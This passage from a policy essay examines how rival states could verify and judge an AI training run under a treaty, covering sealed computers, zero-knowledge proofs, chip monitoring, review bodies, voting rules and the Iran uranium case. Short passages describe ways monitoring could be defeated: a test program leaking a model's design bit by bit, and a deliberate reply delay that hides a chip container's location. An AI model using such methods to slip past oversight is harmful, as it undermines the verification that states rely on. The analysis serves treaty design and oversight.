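One of the chemical rules suggests a better approach. The host can insist that a laboratory test a sample only for the presence of certain listed chemicals. The inspectors then learn what they need and nothing else about what the factory makes. Several AI proposals try to do the same with computations.

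### Reading the data on site

The simplest proposal is to let reviewers read the training data in Ruritania's own building, under supervision and without making copies, as in MIRI's draft treaty. They could see whatever they asked for, follow up on anything odd and question the staff. States could start doing this now, because it needs rules and trained people but no new technology.

Supervision protects the data fairly well because there is so much of it. A person reading 120,000 words a day would need more than a million years to read Ruritania's 83 trillion tokens. Reviewers would have to rely on samples and search programs and could remember only a tiny part of what they saw.

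Reviewers could still learn a state's training methods. A valuable idea about how to train a model may fit in a sentence, and nobody can stop a reviewer from remembering it. Reviewers who visit the data centre could learn other secrets too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware, its security systems and their weaknesses. A state could reduce this risk by keeping its AI chips away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

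### A sealed computer

Reviewers could instead test the model without seeing it. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together. Ruritania would send in an encrypted copy of its model, and Arcadia would send in encrypted tests. A program that both sides had read would first check that the model's cryptographic fingerprint matched the one from the declared run. It would then run Arcadia's tests and release only the result, for example that the model had solved fewer than 10% of a set of hacking puzzles.

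Arcadia would not see the weights, and Ruritania couldn't prepare its model for the puzzles because it would not see them. The same machines could re-run segments of training to check the size of the run.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information. Each gives away at most one bit, so 10,000 of them could give away up to 1,250 bytes, about as much as a 200-word paragraph. That is far too little to copy a 4-terabyte model, but a program written to steal secrets could use those bytes to describe the model's design. Ruritania's engineers would therefore have to read Arcadia's testing program carefully.

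In 2025 some leading AI chips already had part of the necessary technology, "confidential computing" features that let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* judged that this protection probably wouldn't withstand every state's attacks. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so each side might worry that the manufacturer had hidden something inside.

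The neutral data centre still seems to be only a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware could provide checks that rival states would find useful. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues were still calling for more research and testing.

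### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can sometimes prove a claim without revealing the evidence for it. Suppose a Ruritanian official wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

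A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with arithmetic. Ruritania would publish fingerprints of its code, data and finished model, and then prove that running this code on this data produces this model. Arcadia could check the proof on its own computers and learn that the declared computation was genuine and how large it was, without seeing the code, data or weights. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips or send its secrets to a neutral building.

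The difficulty is that producing the proof takes much more computation than the work itself. If it took 1,000 times as much, Ruritania would need almost 400 years to prove the whole run on its chips. It could prove a randomly chosen thousandth of the run in a little under five months, the same time the training took.

Cryptographers have produced such proofs for much smaller computations, and Bucknall and colleagues cite research on using them to protect the weights of finished models. But Baker and colleagues don't include them among their six layers of verification. These proofs are probably the least mature of these options for a frontier run, although they would hide the most.

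A proof would also show only that Ruritania used the data it fingerprinted. It wouldn't show that the data came from where Ruritania said, or rule out that a larger secret model had generated them.

### Meters on hidden chips

Armed forces may be willing to say how many AI chips they have but not where the chips are, since an enemy could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in sealed containers with monitoring equipment. Inspectors from both sides would check each container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place. The equipment would keep reporting how the chips are used, but not their location.

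The equipment could include power meters and devices that measure traffic between chips. Arcadia might learn from these that 5,000 chips had run at full power for three months and exchanged data constantly, which would suggest training. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, such devices can't show what the chips were computing. That protects Ruritania's secrets, but it also means Arcadia couldn't tell a medical model from a military one.

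The container's reports could reveal its location. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. If the container waited 100 milliseconds before answering, the reply could have come from up to 10,000 kilometres farther away. But the delay would also defeat the remote location checks that Scher and Thiergart want to use against smuggling, so inspectors would have to rely on the seals.

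Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in several months of concentrated work, but that new security features inside the chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the outside devices, and list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Hiding the location would help with small military clusters, but not with Ruritania's frontier run, because satellites could find a site that uses as much electricity as a small city, regardless of its meter readings.

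### What such tools can cover

Ruritania and Arcadia would probably have to develop these tools together, because neither would trust a device the other had built alone. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of AI safety research that rivals might share. They consider how far each could make AI more capable, help one side catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge research on verification and on common safety procedures to be less risky than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models.

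Verification can protect secrets well because it mostly confirms claims that a state has already made. Checking that a model learned from a declared dataset need not reveal secrets, unlike finding out what data it learned from. The main danger is that one side might hide a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

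Joint testing is riskier, particularly when the tests concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because experts may have to reveal what they know about them. This is a problem for safety cases, which depend on those tests. A sealed computer would keep the questions secret, but someone would still have to convince Ruritania that questions it couldn't read were fair.

Verification tools are best at checking narrow claims against a record, such as the size of a run or the model's score on an agreed test. They are much less helpful when a state has to explain why a low score means that the model is safe, or why a new training method won't make it deceptive. Reviewers have to understand such an argument before they can accept it, so if it depends on a secret method, they have to learn the method.

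Automated checks help least with a statement of purpose. No program can compare "for medicine and science" with a record of how people used the model, because nobody has used it yet. Ruritania could offer budgets, contracts with hospitals and a list of the ministries that have asked for a copy, but people would have to read these and decide what they meant. If the defence ministry had asked for a copy, disclosing this would reveal the plans Ruritania most wanted to hide, but Ruritania could leave the ministry off the list and nothing in the code, the data or the power readings would show the omission.

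Monitoring could help a little after training. The chips that run the finished model could record how much work they did for each customer, and a sealed program could report that hospitals accounted for 95% of that work without naming them. But Arcadia would mostly want to know about the other 5%, and about any copy of the model on unmonitored chips.

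## Who would judge a justification

Someone would have to read Ruritania's budgets, hospital contracts and list of ministries and decide whether they justify a run of 10^27 FLOP. Ideally, that judge would understand frontier AI, have no stake in the answer, see the secret parts of the file and be able to stop the run. Such a judge would be hard to find, because most people who understand the models work for the companies that build them, and states would rather show their secrets to their own officials than to outsiders.

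| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to stop a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International technical staff | Must recruit from companies and governments | Fairly good, if its posts and budget are secure | Limited, because states fear leaks | Usually none, since it reports to governments |
| Council of leading powers | Borrows its members' experts | Poor, because the members compete | Depends on what the treaty makes states hand over | Strong if the members agree |
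| Network of national AI institutes | Among the best outside the companies | Each institute answers to its own government | Good at home, poor abroad | Depends on the home government |
| National regulators with an international certificate | Varies by country | Each judges its own country's developers | Good | Strong at home, while outsiders can only impose penalties |
| Each rival for itself | Intelligence agencies and friendly companies | None | Whatever it receives or steals | None, short of sanctions or force |

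An international technical staff would resemble the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even people who want such a staff tend not to let it decide alone. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a council to make the key political decisions and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. The agency could study Ruritania's file, but a decision this controversial would probably go to the council. The paper would also allow very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, so Ruritania might learn that no country may train such a model by itself.

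If states don't agree on a judge, each will judge its rivals' justifications for itself. Arcadia would read Ruritania's justification, add what its spies had found and reach its own conclusion. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow worked much like this, and did so fairly well because each side could count the other's missiles. A safety argument leaves more room for opinion, and Arcadia would have a reason to find Ruritania's unconvincing whenever Ruritania was ahead.

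### A council of two rivals

In the full report on MIRI's draft treaty, final authority belongs to an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who holds power in AI. The council appoints the head of the treaty's technical body for four years and can recall that person. It also sets the budget, which its members pay, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other countries to join its debates and could later admit more members.

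The council can act only by consensus, so if its two members disagree, nothing changes. The one exception is an emergency, when the head of the technical body can change the limits on training at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Ruritania has no seat on the council, and a country without one would find it hard to win approval. Its training run is far above the treaty's limit, so it needs an exception that either power can veto, and neither would welcome another competitor. Suppose each member would accept a justification as good as Ruritania's 80% of the time, independently of the other. Ruritania's chance of approval would be 64%. If the council grew to five members, each with a veto, the chance would fall to 33%.

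The council would be much weaker against its own members. Any party can complain about another, and the accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. But these decisions need consensus, and the draft doesn't make an accused member step aside, so China or the United States could block its own punishment. Either could also block an inspection of a suspicious site on its territory.

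Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two powers check on each other directly. The technical body must give both powers everything it learns, unfiltered, and each power also runs its own verification. A state with credible evidence of forbidden development may act alone, using force as a last resort, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In a serious dispute between the two powers, each would still judge for itself, but with much better information than it has now.

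### National institutes that can order a pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed in 2025, would leave the decision to scientists who work for governments. Several countries have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Under the treaty, Ruritania's run would go roughly like this:

1. The institutes decide how much computation brings a run under the treaty and how to count it. They revise the figure as methods improve.
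2. Ruritania trains the model and lets public testers evaluate it at intervals the institutes have approved. The testers can examine the model's internals as well as its answers.
3. Accredited auditors, who may work for private firms, check the developer's security, risk management and attitude to safety. The institutes may also ask for a safety case.
4. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, Ruritania must make sure that development pauses.

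The treaty would ideally cover military models and government projects as well as companies. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, unlike some of the proposals it draws on.

The proposal is unclear about inconclusive evidence, which is where the burden of proof matters most. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. But the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. After ambiguous tests, they might be unable to reach either conclusion. This could happen often. *International Agreements* itself cites the British institute's view that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

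The network would also be less international than it sounds. Deep tests require security clearances, so each institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. If those results were bad, the government that had wanted the training run would have to stop it.

Such bodies are far from having this power, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has the most expertise in testing frontier models within the US government. But it issues no licences, and companies work with it voluntarily. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI probably could not halt a training run that the White House wanted.

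### Judging the regulator instead of the run

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would judge whether Ruritania had a competent regulator. The regulator would judge the training run, so the organisation would never have to read Ruritania's justification for it.

The idea comes from aviation, among other industries. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. The agency can't ground planes, but if the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies.

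For AI, Ruritania would pass laws requiring licences for models above a certain size (10^24 FLOP is the example), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would tell the regulator in advance about its training procedure, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside body would assess the risks. The international organisation would check that Ruritania had the right laws and could enforce them. If Ruritania failed this check, other members would refuse to import products that depended on its AI, and could stop selling it chips.

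Members might have to write these trade bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government acted to stop it. This is a clever part of the plan because governments often lack the will to punish offenders, as the mild consequences for North Korea and Syria suggest.

The plan also protects secrets fairly well, because Ruritania's code and methods stay with its regulator. The organisation would still need some of this knowledge. For example, it can't choose a sensible size limit without knowing how much the best developers can get out of a given amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice.

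This would do little for neighbouring states that doubted a particular training run. The organisation could only withdraw the certificate from the whole country, which would hurt every Ruritanian exporter that used AI, and it would probably hesitate to do so over one weak file. A state's monitoring of its own companies might also be less credible than outside inspection. Hans Blix made this point when he ran the atomic energy agency. He compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that a notice saying the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly, but Trager and colleagues expect the states with the leading companies to monitor those companies themselves.

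A bigger gap is that the plan covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues exclude these because they expect military agreements to take much longer and think civilian rules could help prepare for them. But Ruritania would no longer need a licence if it moved its run to the defence ministry, and a military run is the kind that worries its neighbours most.

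### How a voting rule can decide the case

Suppose the parties have settled on a reviewing body with 12 member states. Ruritania's file is good on security and vague about the defence ministry. At first four members approve and eight don't reply, because they have no experts or don't want to offend Ruritania. Arcadia then forces a debate, after which five members approve, four object and three abstain. When a newspaper reports that the defence ministry has asked for a copy of the model, the count becomes two in favour, eight against and two abstaining.

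| Rule | Most members silent (4 for, 0 against) | After the debate (5 for, 4 against) | After the leak (2 for, 8 against) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence counts as approval, but any member can object | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped |
| A majority of members must approve | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A majority of members must object | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stopped |
| Three-quarters of members must object | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

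The first two columns have the same file, and within each column the members hold the same opinions under either rule. In the middle column, the run is blocked if members must approve it but allowed if members must object to stop it. Even if negotiators spend years on the standard of proof, the voting rule could decide most of the hard cases.

The outcome also depends on whether abstentions count. If they didn't, five votes to four would be a majority for approval, and Ruritania could start training after the debate. Under the silence rule, the outcome depends on who can object. In this example any member can, as in many diplomatic bodies, but in the version of MIRI's treaty on the book's website, the agency has that power.

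Whether silence counts as approval also matters when the reviewing body has more files than it can read. If it receives 40 files in a month and can read only 25, the other 15 training runs go ahead when silence counts as approval. Under a rule that requires explicit approval, those 15 runs have to wait, even though they may all be harmless.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a three-quarters rule, but it applies to stopping a challenge inspection. That takes 31 votes on the 41-member executive council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If Arcadia asked to inspect Ruritania's furniture warehouse under this rule, eight of the 12 members in the example couldn't prevent the visit.

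Such a high bar favours whatever happens by default. Under the convention, inspections go ahead by default, and an unnecessary one does limited harm. If a treaty copied the rule for training runs, the runs would go ahead by default, and a state with four reliable allies on the body could never have its run blocked. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention but reverse the default by requiring the council's consensus before an inspection can start, so one veto would be enough to block it.

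### Iran's uranium

The dispute over Iran's uranium is probably the closest real case of judging a claimed civilian purpose. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%. A country that has reached 60% has done nearly all the work needed to reach 90%.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant. It said it would use the uranium to make molybdenum for the medical isotopes hospitals use in scans, but its president, Hassan Rouhani, also described the step as a response to the sabotage. The medical explanation was technically possible, and in 2022 Iran made about 2 kilograms of the material into targets for producing molybdenum. However, the large producers of medical isotopes had mostly switched to uranium enriched below 20%, and by May 2025 Iran had about 400 kilograms at 60%, some 200 times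 the amount it had made into targets.

Britain, France and Germany said as early as April 2021 that Iran had no credible civilian need for enrichment at this level. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that only countries making bombs reached it. The agency was more careful in its formal reports, where it gave the quantity and purity of the uranium and expressed serious concern that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such material. In May 2025 the agency also reported no credible sign that Iran was still running the kind of secret, structured nuclear programme it had run until the early 2000s.

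On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two didn't vote. The board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, for which inspectors had physical evidence. Despite four years of argument about the purpose of Iran's 60% uranium, the board didn't rule on whether it was for medicine, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment that would have settled the question.

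The voting rule also mattered. Abstentions didn't count, so the resolution passed by a wide margin, 19 votes to three. If it had needed three-quarters of the 35 members, it would have fallen eight votes short.

On the day of the vote, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany started the process. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were hit again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear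 watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. Iran told the UN nuclear agency that the two couldn't discuss monitoring while Iran was under threat of attack, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, Murphy reports.

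While they had access, the agency's staff could weigh the uranium, measure its purity and compare the quantity with the stated use. They couldn't establish what Iran's leaders meant to do with it. Governments had to decide that, and they disagreed, partly along alliance lines. Two of them then acted on their own judgement, and the inspectors could no longer check even the facts they used to. The agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and nobody outside Iran can account for the highly enriched uranium.

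An AI agency could divide the work in the same way. Its staff would report the size of Ruritania's run, the model's test scores and who had received copies, and governments would decide whether these were acceptable. But the staff would have less to compare the run against than inspectors had in Iran. Specialists know roughly how much uranium a country needs for medical isotopes, and at what purity, but nobody knows how much computation a good medical model needs. A reviewer therefore couldn't say that 10^27 FLOP was 200 times too much.

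### Whose tests would the judge use?

Even factual findings about a model depend on who wrote the tests. Dong, the Tsinghua University researcher who wants tamper-evident records of what models do, thinks the present system favours American companies. She argues that AI safety terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" are also "tools of industrial policy" that protect certain firms, control access to markets and make export controls sound respectable.

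Her main example is Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to selected institutions in April 2026. Somebody had to classify the model as dangerous enough to restrict, and she says they relied mostly on American standards for American products. She thinks access had more to do with geopolitical camps than with anyone's safety record.

Some evidence supports this. Asia Society reports that American export-control officials barred foreign nationals from using a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, because foreign adversaries and others might get around its safeguards. A rule based on nationality treats a careful hospital in Singapore worse than a careless one in Ohio. Asia Society also describes some American assessments of Chinese models as politicised. But if a model is very good at finding security flaws, keeping it from hostile intelligence services is a real safety measure, and an American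 company lost customers because of the restriction. Dong accepts that the risks are genuine but complains that outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, and she seems right about that.

Tests can favour one side even when nobody intends it. Suppose a reviewing body adopts a set of questions that American laboratories have used for years. American developers have had time to train their models on similar questions, so their models do well. Ruritania's model might be just as safe but score lower because its developers had never seen such questions.

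The United States worries that China will reject these tests and offer only promises. Dong fairly describes Washington's view that a safety pledge no outsider can check gives little reassurance, however sincere it is. A judge who rejected the American tests without replacing them would have no evidence about either country's models.

She proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere design the tests together. They would agree which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer needs before release, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing model parameters or trade secrets. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and keep checking instead of issuing a single certificate. She admits that people would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from.

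Ruritania and Arcadia could each write half of the hacking puzzles. Suppose the limit is 10%, and Ruritania's model solves 6% of its own side's puzzles and 14% of Arcadia's. The average is 10%, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand whether the limit applies to each half or to the average. If it applies to each half, Arcadia could make any model fail by writing very easy puzzles. Testing all the puzzles on human novices first would show whether Arcadia's half was far too easy or Ruritania's far too hard.

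### Are there enough reviewers?

Trager and colleagues observed in 2023 that a few private organisations held most of the expertise needed to write technical standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. They quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

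Reviewing a run is easier than leading one, just as a building inspector doesn't need to be an architect, and a single body could do it with a fairly small staff. If states had to justify 30 runs a year, and each review took 15 people two months, the body would need 75 full-time reviewers. If it approved runs in four stages, each requiring that much work, it would need 300. But if ten countries each did their own four-stage reviews, they would need 3,000 reviewers in total, which is more than half the number of technical staff at the top AI companies.

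It may be harder to find reviewers whom both sides trust. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would leave very few candidates who have trained a large model. But if such people are allowed to serve, Ruritania will suspect that Arcadia's reviewers are still loyal to their old employers or hope to return to them. Good pay and a ban on returning to the industry for some years would help, though the ban would deter some candidates.

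Some people outside the companies are qualified to judge a justification. METR and the British institute have both found problems that developers had missed or played down. Since April 2024, America's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society. The government's nuclear experts know things about weapons that AI companies mostly don't, but they could hardly share their tests with an international panel.

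China also has few people with both expertise and authority. *International Agreements* cites research that identified five Chinese institutions that together did much of the work of a safety institute in 2024, but Asia Society finds no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies that have this power mostly can't do the testing. An international panel could recruit people who can test models, but only governments could give its decisions any force.

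A panel could also divide the work by difficulty. Private auditors might run standard tests, which only require them to query the model, while public experts with security clearances examine its internals. Neither group would be much help in judging a training method that Ruritania had just invented. Ruritania's own engineers and their competitors in Arcadia would be best qualified to do that.
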